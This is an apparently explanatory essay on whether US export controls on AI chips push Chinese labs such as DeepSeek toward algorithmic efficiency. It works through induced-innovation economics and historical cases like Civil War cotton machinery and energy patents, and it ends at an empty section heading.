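# Does scarce compute drive algorithmic progress? Induced innovation theory and the evidence from AI

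## What does it mean to say that scarce compute drives algorithmic progress?

Induced innovation is the idea in economics that when an input becomes expensive or hard to get, inventors look for methods that use less of it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which made computing power scarce for Chinese AI developers while their American rivals kept buying. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in long chains of reasoning, and a public dispute began over whether the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards better algorithms. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, released the month before, which the company reported had cost only $5.6 million to train.

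*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary, was an early and blunt statement of the case that "scarcity fosters innovation". It argued that engineers with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it well, while engineers in China know they cannot keep adding the best chips and so work on training models more efficiently. On this argument, the export controls may be speeding up the Chinese AI development they were meant to hold back.

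A week later Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They granted that scarcity may give developers a reason to work on efficiency, but argued that it also limits how many experiments a lab can run and how far it can scale up what it finds. Amodei, who runs the American competitor Anthropic and favours stricter export controls, went further in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, denying that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. The idea was still current in 2026, when *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* described China's ability to innovate under constraint through compute-efficient models and software optimisation.

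Much of what the two sides say is compatible. A lab can turn to efficiency research because it is short of chips and still find fewer improvements than it would have with more chips.

### Compute and what labs use it for

Compute is the computing work available to a developer. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or, when they mean the hardware, in operations per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require human skill. Compute is the only physical input of the three. A government can keep chips out of a country, but anyone can copy a published algorithm.

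A lab uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model people will use. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas before that run, including the ones that fail. The rest goes into running finished models to answer users.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and the rest of the money paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The figures also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a poor measure of how much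 compute the company needed to learn what to train.

Serving users competes with research for the same hardware. Lin Junyang, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in a discussion published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* that meeting delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. He estimated the overall American advantage in compute at perhaps one to two orders of magnitude. If a lab serves its customers first, a chip shortage can therefore reduce its research compute by a larger proportion than its total compute.

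### Algorithmic progress and how to measure it

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the number of operations needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Algorithmic progress is separate from hardware progress, which makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change how many are needed.

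The usual measure of a single method's improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculate it by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one using the old method and one using the new. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C.

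Suppose a lab uses 10²⁴ operations for each model, and the old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ to match the new one's performance. The gain is a factor of 3. If the gain is the same at every model size, the lab could instead have kept its old performance and used a third of the operations.

The gain from a new method often varies with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. When f rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a lab with little compute gains less from it than a lab with a lot. Davidson and colleagues also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be equivalent to five times the compute in general. For example, a model that has learned to use a calculator has improved at arithmetic but not at much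 else.

Amodei calls the same quantity a "compute multiplier". In his example, a twofold improvement lets a company get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He observes that companies typically respond to such gains by spending more, because a better model is worth so much to them. An efficient method is therefore as useful to a lab with a hundred thousand chips as to the lab that invented it because it had too few, and more useful if its gain grows with scale.

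### Four claims under one slogan

"Scarcity fosters innovation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is routinely offered for another.

The *direction claim* is that scarce compute leads a lab's researchers to devote a larger share of their effort to methods that save operations, memory or traffic between chips.

The *lab-rate claim* is that the restricted lab makes more algorithmic progress than it would have made with more chips. This claim is about how much the lab discovers, and a lab can devote all its effort to efficiency and still discover less.

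The *world-rate claim* is that restricting a lab's compute speeds up algorithmic progress worldwide, because the lab publishes its methods and others adopt them. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous Archimedes (2025) argued that Chinese labs short of compute concentrate on efficiency and publish their methods, which American labs then combine with their own larger budgets, in effect delegating the efficiency research. Ryan Greenblatt replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one, so the slowdown in the restricted labs probably outweighs the benefit. Archimedes partly agreed, but pointed out that a lab duplicating others' research adds to the world's total only if it works faster than they do, so a slower lab on an unusual path might add more. Neither could quantify the tradeoff.

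The *compensation claim* is that better algorithms make up for the missing compute, so the restricted lab's models end up as good as they would have been without the controls. Brookings suggests that the controls may be accelerating China's progress, which requires a claim at least close to this strong. A lab's strength is roughly its training compute multiplied by the gain from its methods. If controls cut training compute to a third, that gain must be three times what it would otherwise have been for the lab's models to be as good.

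A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A lab runs 100 experiments a year, 40 of them on saving compute, and every 20 of those produce one method that halves the compute needed. Export controls then cut the lab's hardware to a third of what it was, a cut that Greenblatt thought plausible for China under good enforcement. As induced innovation theory predicts, the lab raises the share of its experiments on saving compute from 40% to about 75%.

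| | Full supply of chips | Supply cut to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the year | 100 | 33 |
| Of these, on saving compute | 40 | 25 |
| Compute-equivalent gain found | 4 | 2.4 |
| Training compute | 1 | 0.33 |
| Training compute × gain | 4 | 0.8 |

The direction claim is true here by a wide margin. The lab-rate claim is false, because the lab finds a gain of 2.4 instead of 4. The world also makes less algorithmic progress if the lab publishes everything in either case and nobody else was about to find the same methods. The gain doesn't compensate for the scarce compute, since the lab ends the year with a fifth of the strength it would otherwise have had.

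The result depends on how badly labs neglect efficiency when chips are plentiful. If the lab had originally given only 20 experiments to saving compute, it would have found a gain of 2 with all its chips and 2.4 with a third of them, and the lab-rate claim would be true. Compensation would still fail, because a gain of 2.4 on a third of the chips gives 0.8, compared with 2 on all of them. The example also assumes that all experiments use the same amount of compute and are equally informative. A lab with few chips may run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, and Lin Junyang remarked that rich labs seem to waste chips on training many things that prove useless.

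### The missing comparison

The direction claim is the easiest to check. Checking it requires a record of what a lab worked on before and after its chips became scarce, preferably with the engineers' own account of why they built a given method, and a comparison with labs that had no such shortage. The comparison is needed because labs everywhere work on efficiency. Lin and Heim estimate that the compute needed for the same performance has halved about every eight months over the long run, and they note that American companies also optimise within fixed budgets and release smaller models.

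Testing the lab-rate claim means comparing the gains a restricted lab finds with the gains the same lab and staff would have found with more chips. Nobody can observe the second set of gains, so writers on both sides use a proxy for it.

Amodei compares DeepSeek-V3 with the industry trend. He guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and he places the model about a factor of two behind the leading American models of the year before. On those assumptions, a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would be normal, and he thinks DeepSeek did no better than that. If he is right, DeepSeek did not progress faster than the trend, but this doesn't show whether it would have been ahead of the trend or behind it with more chips, which is what the lab-rate claim is about.

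RAND argues that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the industry, and they do not. This is a fair argument against the compensation claim, but it has little bearing on the direction claim. It is also weak evidence about the lab rate, because start-ups are short of money and staff as well as chips. The Diplomat (2025) only conjectures that, without export controls, Chinese companies might have followed the American path of massive capital investment. That is possible, but investing heavily would not have stopped them from inventing efficient methods too.

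To test the claim that scarce compute speeds up algorithmic progress worldwide, we would need to know whether other labs adopted the published methods and how soon they would have found them on their own. Secrecy makes this hard to determine. RAND notes that American companies may already have made similar discoveries and kept them private.

A small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't by itself show that better algorithms compensated for scarce chips. It could also come from chips bought before a ban or smuggled after it, or from learning what works by watching the leaders, which Denain and Wu describe as a way for followers to skip costly experiments. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded from benchmark scores that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. For chipmaking, the article considers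 what Chinese factories would have bought and built without the restrictions, but for models it only compares China with the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his own view of the counterfactual in 2024, when he said that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2025

The U.S. export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, changed several times, and those changes are the closest thing to an experiment on this subject. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) is the source for all the main changes except the last.

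- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.
- October 2023: BIS closes that gap by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which catches the A800 and H800. Nvidia follows with the H20, which has fewer cores but ample fast memory.
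- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and adds 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to its list of restricted parties.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, meant to stop China from obtaining chips and computing power through third countries. The Trump administration abandons it in May.
- Spring and summer 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20, then approves sales on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators raise security concerns about the chip.
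- December 2025: President Trump announces an easing for certain more advanced Nvidia chips. The rule takes effect on 15 January 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

A further rule, which BIS released in November 2026, reaches computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

Scarcity arrived later than the rule changes, and unevenly. DeepSeek had assembled a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the first controls and could keep using it afterwards. The press reported on the memory restrictions in July 2024, five months before the rule, which left time to stockpile. The type of scarcity also changed. According to RAND, the H800 matched the H100 in computing performance, while the H20 offered 6.7 times less. A lab training on the H800 in 2023 or 2024 was therefore short of bandwidth between chips more than of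 raw operations. If scarcity does steer research, the H800 should have pushed engineers towards methods that cut communication between chips, and the H20 towards methods that cut arithmetic.

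## What does the economics of induced innovation predict?

The British economist John Hicks introduced the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs encourages invention, especially invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". A factor is an input to production, such as labour or capital. Hicks did not work out how a firm decides what to research. Economists have tried to do so since the 1960s, and have found some conditions under which he is right and others under which scarcity discourages invention.

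### Salter's objection

W. E. G. Salter argued against the idea in 1960 on the grounds that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which input the saving comes from. When wages rise, the firm welcomes any invention that cuts costs, including one that saves fuel or machinery. By the same reasoning, an AI lab gains as much from saving a million dollars on data labelling as from saving a million on chips, so expensive chips would be a reason to look for savings on every input.

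One reply is that the same percentage saving is worth more on a large bill than on a small one. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff and data. A method that needs 10% less compute saves $6 million, while one that cuts staff and data spending by 10% saves $4 million. If the two methods are equally hard to find, the lab should look for the one that saves compute, even though it values a dollar saved on either equally.

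The lab can end up saving compute without aiming to. Kemp-Benedict's *Cost share induced technological change and Kaldor's stylized facts* describes firms that search at random, close to what they already do, and adopt whatever is profitable at current prices. Suppose the lab finds a method that uses 10% less compute but 12% more of everything else. With the budget above, the method saves $6 million on compute and adds $4.8 million in other costs, so the lab adopts it. If the lab spent $50 million on each, the method would save $5 million and add $6 million, so the lab would reject it. The larger compute's share of costs, the more compute-saving methods the lab adopts.

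This reply depends on the share of costs, however, and a higher price doesn't always mean a higher share. If compute doubles in price and the lab uses half as much, it spends the same as before. Whether the share rises depends on how easily one input replaces another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm cuts its use of an input, relative to the others, when that input's relative price goes up by 1%. When σ is below 1, use falls by less than the price rises, so the input takes a larger share of costs, and economists call the inputs complements. When σ is above 1, use falls by more, the share shrinks, and the inputs are called substitutes.

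### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy built cost shares into a formal model in 1964. He assumed an "innovation possibility frontier", a curve that gives the fastest possible improvement in one input for each rate of improvement in the other. Along this curve, faster progress on one input means slower progress on the other.

Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, sets out the model in equations for labour and capital. With compute as one input and everything else as the other, let s be compute's share of costs, and let g_C and g_X be the rates at which the two inputs become more productive. The firm chooses the point on the frontier that maximises

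s × g_C + (1 − s) × g_X

Suppose the frontier is g_C² + g_X² = 100, with both rates in percent per year. If compute accounts for half of costs, the best choice is to improve both inputs by 7.1% a year. If compute's share rises to two thirds, the best choice becomes 8.9% for compute and 4.5% for the rest. This supports the direction claim, that scarcity leads researchers to devote more of their effort to saving compute. But Kennedy assumed that the frontier stays where it is when an input becomes scarce, so his model can't support the lab-rate claim, that the restricted lab makes more algorithmic progress overall.

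Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps showed in 1965 that the process settles down if σ is below 1. As compute-saving methods accumulate, the lab gets more from its chips, compute's share of costs falls back, and the extra incentive to save compute fades. If σ is above 1, the process reinforces itself, because each improvement in an input raises that input's share of costs further. *Unemployment and Innovation*, a later working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, also finds that the economy reaches a stable outcome when σ is below 1, but oscillates on the way.

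Even in the stable case, a lab that permanently loses half its chips does not catch up to where it would have been. When compute's share returns to its old level, compute and the other inputs are back in their old proportion, measured by the work they can do. But the lab sped up progress on compute by slowing progress on everything else, so it has less of both than it would have had. The compensation claim, that better algorithms fully make up for the missing chips, therefore fails in the model that most clearly supports the direction claim.

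William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that the frontier isn't based on how research is done. Nobody in the model pays for research, and the frontier doesn't depend on what inventors already know. Kennedy also assumed that firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction rather than their profits. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) argues that this goal is hard to justify, as Nordhaus and Paul Samuelson had before.

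That shortcut avoided a problem with increasing returns. If a firm doubles all its inputs and also doubles what each of them can do, its output goes up fourfold. With returns like these, a firm that takes prices as given has no most profitable size, because it can always increase its profit by growing. Economists had no good way to handle this until they brought monopolistic competition into growth theory around 1990.

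Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, dealt with part of Nordhaus's objection in advance. They modelled a profit-maximising firm with a fixed research budget and found that its best choice of technical change depends on its initial technology, input prices and the relative cost of each kind of change. That relative cost could matter a great deal for AI. Testing a new training method usually requires training models, so a chip shortage can make a compute-saving method both more valuable and more expensive to discover.

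### Directed technical change

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) replaced Kennedy's shortcut with profit-seeking inventors. In the model, some companies invent machines that others use. Each inventor has a monopoly on its own machine, which works with only one input. Inventors therefore choose which input to invent for by comparing profits, and two forces affect those profits when an input becomes scarce.

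The price effect favours inventions that work with the scarce input, because goods made with that input become more expensive and a machine that helps to make them earns more. The market-size effect favours inventions that work with the abundant input, because an inventor can sell more machines when there is more of the input to use them with.

The two can be combined in one formula. Let C be the quantity of compute and X the quantity of everything else. If technology doesn't change, the price effect moves in step with the relative price of compute, which varies with C/X to the power −1/σ. The market-size effect is proportional to C/X itself. Multiplying them gives

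relative reward for improving compute ∝ (C/X)^(−1/σ) × (C/X) = (C/X)^((σ−1)/σ)

Now cut compute by half, with the other inputs and the technology fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Relative price of compute | Relative quantity of compute | Relative reward for improving compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |

At σ = 0.5, the shortage doubles the reward for improving compute relative to the reward for improving other inputs. At σ = 2, the relative reward falls to about 71% of its earlier level, and inventors shift toward improving the other inputs. Hicks's prediction therefore holds only if compute and the other inputs are complements.

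The formula also describes a lab that invents methods for its own use. A method that lets every chip do 1% more work is worth as much to the lab as 1% more chips. Its value is therefore proportional to the number of chips times the value of each, and so to compute's share of income, which is why Kennedy's model gives the same answer. If compute starts with half of income, halving the amount of compute at σ = 0.5 raises its share to two thirds, as in the example above. At σ = 2 the share drops to 41%, and on the same frontier the lab would improve compute by 5.8% a year and everything else by 8.2%.

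In both cases the lab comes to depend less on chips. If the inputs are complements, its researchers find ways to get more out of each chip. If they are substitutes, its researchers improve whatever can replace chips, for example by making better use of expert-written data. Acemoglu presents the general version as a new result of the theory: when an input becomes more abundant, the technology that follows raises its relative value, and a shortage has the opposite effect. A lab may therefore respond to export controls with inventions that have little to do with efficient training, and a study that looked only for efficient algorithms would miss them.

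The theory also suggests why a lab short of chips might do its own research instead of copying. Acemoglu describes a model he built with Fabrizio Zilibotti in which rich countries do all the research and poorer countries copy the results. Inventors earn nothing from the copies, so they design for the skilled workers who are plentiful at home, and the technology suits the poorer countries less well. If American labs likewise design methods for very large clusters, a Chinese lab that copies those methods doesn't have the hardware they were made for.

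### When does scarcity raise the level of technology?

The relative reward for efficiency research can double even as the reward itself falls, if the reward for improving other inputs falls proportionally more. To assess the lab-rate claim, we need to know how the absolute reward for efficiency research changes.

The historian H. J. Habakkuk claimed that American industry advanced faster than British industry in the 19th century because American workers were scarce. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, shows that scarcity encourages technological advances if they lower the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker would add. Scarcity discourages advances that raise the marginal product.

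The reason is that machines and workers affect each other's usefulness symmetrically. If a better machine makes an extra worker less useful, then an extra worker also makes the better machine less useful, so removing workers makes it more useful. In calculus, both effects are the same cross-derivative of output.

For compute, write output as Y = F(AC, X). Here A is the compute-equivalent gain of the lab's methods, so AC is its effective compute. Assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling AC and X doubles output. One more chip adds A × F₁, where F₁ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. When a better method raises A by 1%, two things happen to the value of that chip:

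- The chip does 1% more work.
- Effective compute becomes 1% more plentiful, so each unit of it is worth less, by (1 − s)/σ percent.

The second figure follows from constant returns. The percentage change in F₁ for each 1% of extra effective compute is AC × F₁₁/F₁. Under constant returns, AC × F₁₁ = −X × F₁₂ and σ = F₁F₂/(Y × F₁₂). Substituting both gives −(X × F₂/Y)/σ. Since X × F₂/Y is the other inputs' share of income, 1 − s, this equals −(1 − s)/σ.

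A better method therefore lowers the marginal product of chips when (1 − s)/σ is greater than 1, or

σ < 1 − s

This is a stricter condition than σ < 1. σ has to be below 0.7 if compute earns 30% of income, and below 0.4 if it earns 60%. The condition never holds at σ = 1, which economists often use as a starting point because it makes the algebra easy.

In this example, a lab has σ = 0.5 and its compute initially earns 20% of income. Its output is 1/(0.2/C + 0.8/X), and X stays at 1 while C halves repeatedly. The reward for a 1% improvement in compute is output multiplied by compute's share of income. Both reward columns are scaled to start at 1.

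| Compute | Output | Compute's share | Relative reward for improving compute | Actual reward for improving compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 33% | 2 | 1.39 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 50% | 4 | 1.56 |
| 1/8 | 0.42 | 67% | 8 | 1.39 |
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 80% | 16 | 1.00 |

The first two cuts make efficiency research more rewarding. After that, compute's share exceeds 50%, so σ is no longer below 1 − s. Each further cut then makes the research less rewarding, because the lab's output is too small for a percentage improvement to be worth much. At a sixteenth of its original compute, the lab's incentive to improve compute relative to its other inputs is 16 times as strong as at the start, but its overall incentive to do research on compute is no stronger.

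The condition applies to methods that get more work out of chips. Under constant returns, a chip shortage always lowers the value of a method that makes the other inputs more productive, because those inputs need chips to work with. Scarcity is more likely to encourage methods that replace the scarce input, because they tend to lower its marginal product. Acemoglu finds this tendency in machines that take over tasks from workers. The equivalent in AI would be a method that removes a computation, such as storing a result instead of recalculating it.

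Another result in Acemoglu's paper is a problem for the backfire argument. If firms choose their own technology in competitive markets, and nobody else benefits from what they learn, a small shortage may change their technology, but the change adds nothing to net output. The firms had already chosen the technology that was best after subtracting its cost, so a slightly different one can't have been better. By the same reasoning, a lab with plenty of chips would already have done any efficiency project it knew to be worth more than its cost.

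The shortage can produce a real gain only if one of these assumptions fails. The lab may have been neglecting efficiency research that would have been profitable. Or others may benefit from its methods, for example because it publishes them. In that case the lab does less research than would be best for the world, and a push towards more is useful. The theory therefore fits the world-rate claim, that restrictions speed up algorithmic progress worldwide, better than the idea that a well-run lab profits from its own shortage.

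### Matching a model and building the best one

A machine that saves labour on each bolt of cotton is worth most where wages are high, but high wages also shrink the industry that would use it. How these two effects apply to AI labs depends on what the labs are trying to do.

Suppose a lab wants to match an existing model and would need 10²⁴ operations to do so with its current methods. If it can get that much compute, it doesn't need a better method. If it can get only half, it needs a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to reach its target. The shortage makes efficiency more valuable because the target stays the same when the supply of chips shrinks.

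If a lab wants to build the most capable model it can with 10²⁴ operations, a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives it the equivalent of another 10²⁴. With half the chips, the same gain gives it only half as much extra compute. Each extra operation is worth more to a lab with less compute, but this outweighs the smaller number of extra operations only if σ is below 1 − s.

The lab with a fixed target has a much easier condition to meet, provided it can replace some of the missing compute with staff or data. When the price of compute rises by 1%, the lab uses σ(1 − s) percent less of it. If σ(1 − s) is below 1, the lab's total spending on compute rises, which makes any percentage saving worth more. So scarcity encourages compute-saving research whenever σ is below 1/(1 − s).

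If compute accounts for 40% of costs, the limit is 0.6 for the lab that wants the best model and 1.67 for the lab with a fixed target. At σ = 0.8, the same shortage makes efficiency research less rewarding for the first lab and more rewarding for the second. A lab that catches up with the leaders and then tries to pass them may move from the second position to the first. A lab can also be in both positions at once. It may have to serve a certain number of users with a model of a certain quality, which is a fixed target, while its training team tries to build the best model possible. Scarcity would then encourage efficiency research more in serving than in training.

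### How a limit on chips acts like a higher price

Hicks wrote about prices, whereas export controls limit which chips a company can buy and how many. Economists connect the two through the shadow price, which is the value to the company of one more chip.

Suppose a lab can buy chips for $30,000 each. Without controls, it would keep buying until one more chip was worth exactly $30,000 to it. Now suppose controls limit it to half that number, and one more chip would be worth $80,000 to it, although the list price is still $30,000. A software improvement that does the work of one more chip is then worth $80,000 too, so the lab should plan its research as if chips cost that much.

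Acemoglu shows that in competitive markets an imposed wage rise has the same effect on technology as a fall in the supply of labour, provided that firms use less of an input when its price rises, even after technology has adjusted. In his example, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment by almost half, from 1/64 to 1/125. An index of how far machines have taken over tasks rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Output may still fall, because fewer people are working.

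A limit on chips, though, leaves a lab with money that a higher price would have taken. The lab can spend that money on engineers or data instead, which makes a shift towards research easier to pay for. The shadow price also applies to whichever resource is scarce, which for a lab using Nvidia's H800 was bandwidth between chips more than computing speed.

A lab benefits from a new method for as long as it uses it, so its incentive to develop one also depends on how valuable it expects chips to be over those years. A stockpile or a rumour that the controls will be relaxed lowers that expected value. If the lab expects to get its chips next year, it has little reason to work on doing without them now.

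### Two elasticities

The conditions so far all concern how compute combines with other inputs to produce AI services, meaning trained models and their answers to users. Compute is also an input to AI research.

In Acemoglu's 2014 version of the model, research output depends on scientists and existing knowledge. This partly answers Nordhaus's objection and allows progress on an input to build mainly on past progress on the same input. If compute-saving methods work that way, a few years of shortage could give a lab a lasting advantage in finding them. But the scarce input has no role in research in the model, so a shortage of workers changes what inventors want to invent without affecting their ability to invent it.

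An AI lab needs compute to test its ideas, so its research has a second elasticity of substitution, between experimental compute and researchers' time. If this elasticity is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about each one they run or relying more on theory, whereas if it is low, they have to wait for results.

Suppose researchers and experimental compute initially contribute equally to research, and the lab loses 90% of its experimental compute but keeps all its researchers. Research output falls to 43% of its initial level if the elasticity in research is 2, and to 18% if the elasticity is 0.5.

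A low elasticity in producing AI services therefore strengthens the case for induced innovation, because it makes a scarce chip very valuable and leads researchers to look for ways to use fewer. A low elasticity in producing ideas weakens the case, because researchers who are short of chips can't test what they think of. Someone who argues that compute is a complement to skilled people could be supporting either side, depending on which kind of production they mean. The two elasticities can differ, and we can learn little about one from an estimate of the other.

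Suppose the lab in this example used to devote a third of its research to saving compute and now devotes all of it, tripling the share. If the elasticity in research is 2, the lab makes 1.3 times as much progress on efficiency as before, since 3 × 0.43 is 1.3. If the elasticity is 0.5, the lab makes only 55% as much progress, even with every researcher working on efficiency. Economists have tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research, and their estimates bear directly on whether redirected effort can outweigh lost experiments.

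## What happened to invention when other industries lost an input?

Economists test induced innovation by looking for industries where an input became scarce for reasons unrelated to invention, such as a war or an embargo. If inventors then change what they work on, the shortage is a likely cause. The best-documented cases involve cotton, energy and goods that the United States stopped selling to Chinese firms.

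### Cotton machinery during the American Civil War

In 1860, Britain got 77% of its raw cotton imports from the American South and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union Navy blockaded Southern ports, and the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) studied how the shortage affected British patents for cotton machinery.

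Indian cotton was a poor replacement for American cotton. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that worked well on American cotton tended to cut Indian fibre into shorter pieces. Traders on the way to the ports also added dirt and salt water to increase its weight. To use this cotton, the industry needed better gins to remove the seeds, better openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the fibre, and carding machines that removed more dirt.

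The British Patent Office sorted patents into detailed categories, so Hanlon could compare these three kinds of machine with 19 other kinds of preparation and spinning machinery from 1855 to 1876. Before the war, the three made up 4–6% of patents in the group. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867. He estimated from regressions that patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the others. Because only three categories were involved, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three, and almost none showed so large an effect.

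Manufacturers also built the new machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, had sold no gins just before the war, then produced four successive gin designs in about four years. It also took 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Inventors patented improvements to carding machines first, and gin patents peaked later, in 1863–64. Gins often had to be completely new machines, and British firms had little experience making them.

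This is strong evidence for the direction claim. It also gives some support to a claim about the rate of invention, because total patents for preparation and spinning machinery rose during the war. Patents for weaving and finishing did not rise, nor did patents in other industries.

The new machines made up for only a small part of the lost cotton. Hanlon estimates that in 1862 British mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used, by weight, compared with 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–68, waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%, a reduction of 19–30%. A pound of Indian cotton then produced 0.82 to 0.85 pounds of yarn, up from 0.78, which is a gain of only 5–8%. The machines may also have raised productivity in ways other than reducing waste. But the industry's production recovered when the war ended and imports rebounded.

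Inventors in this case focused on making Indian cotton easier to use rather than on making cloth with less American cotton. That fits directed technical change theory if the two kinds of cotton were substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated it at 1.96. Hanlon's estimates were above 5.5, but he had too little data to be precise.

Prices moved as the theory predicts for a high elasticity. India's share of British cotton imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect when it suddenly became more plentiful. Its relative price began to rise in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed at least that high into the 1870s. New machines had made Indian cotton more useful, so mills would pay more for it.

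Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low for most of the period. Brazil and Egypt had each supplied only about 3% of British cotton imports before the war. People in the trade thought neither country could expand its crop enough to replace the American crop, so a machine designed for either kind of cotton would have had few buyers.

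Inventors also had reason to think the shortage would last, which made a new gin a better investment. In August 1862 *The Economist* predicted that Southern cotton would be scarcer and more expensive for some time, "perhaps for ever", however the war ended. Many people doubted that the South could grow as much without slavery.

Hanlon also considers whether machine makers learned by doing. Once they were producing equipment for Indian cotton, they may have come across improvements without deliberately choosing that line of research. He leaves the question open. He also suggests that mills in continental Europe, Japan, China and India may have benefited most, which used more Indian cotton than British mills did and bought British machines. In that case, a shortage in one country produced inventions that were worth more to others, as in the world-rate claim about AI.

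### Energy prices and energy patents

Disruptions to supply from the Middle East abruptly raised oil prices in the 1970s. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* treats this episode as a test of whether crises encourage invention. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) analysed US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to significantly more patenting of energy technologies. The quality of existing knowledge, measured using patent citations, also strongly increased patenting, so high prices led to more inventions in fields where earlier work gave inventors something useful to build on.

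Popp's dependent variable was each technology's share of all successful US patent applications. He explains in *Lessons From Patents* (2003) that using a share keeps a general rise in patenting, such as one caused by a change in the law, from looking like a rise in energy research. But the share can rise whether inventors add energy research to their other work or replace other work with it. The study is therefore good evidence that high prices changed the direction of invention, but it doesn't show whether they increased invention overall.

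Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins tried to separate the direction of innovation from its rate by following the air conditioners and water heaters on sale in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993. *Fueling the innovative process* reports that they found "little evidence of significant inducement effects on overall technological change". Manufacturers offered more efficient models as energy prices rose, but these models had already been technically possible. An AI lab short of chips might also become more efficient by adopting published methods it had ignored, without adding to anyone's knowledge of algorithms.

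Popp found that inventors respond quickly to higher energy prices, but that research within a field becomes less productive over time. A burst of energy research therefore may not last long, though its results remain useful. In an earlier paper, Popp (1998) simulated a 10% energy tax using data on patents and energy consumption in 13 industries. In the short run, firms saved more energy by switching to other inputs than by inventing. In the long run, the savings from invention were much larger because each year's research added to the knowledge already available.

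The response also depends on who already works in the field. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy technologies. It estimates that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon, a measure of the damage done by emissions, would increase clean electricity patents by about a third. Much of the increase would come from people who already invent in clean energy. An industry with few such people may therefore respond weakly even to a large price rise.

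### Chinese importers after 2007

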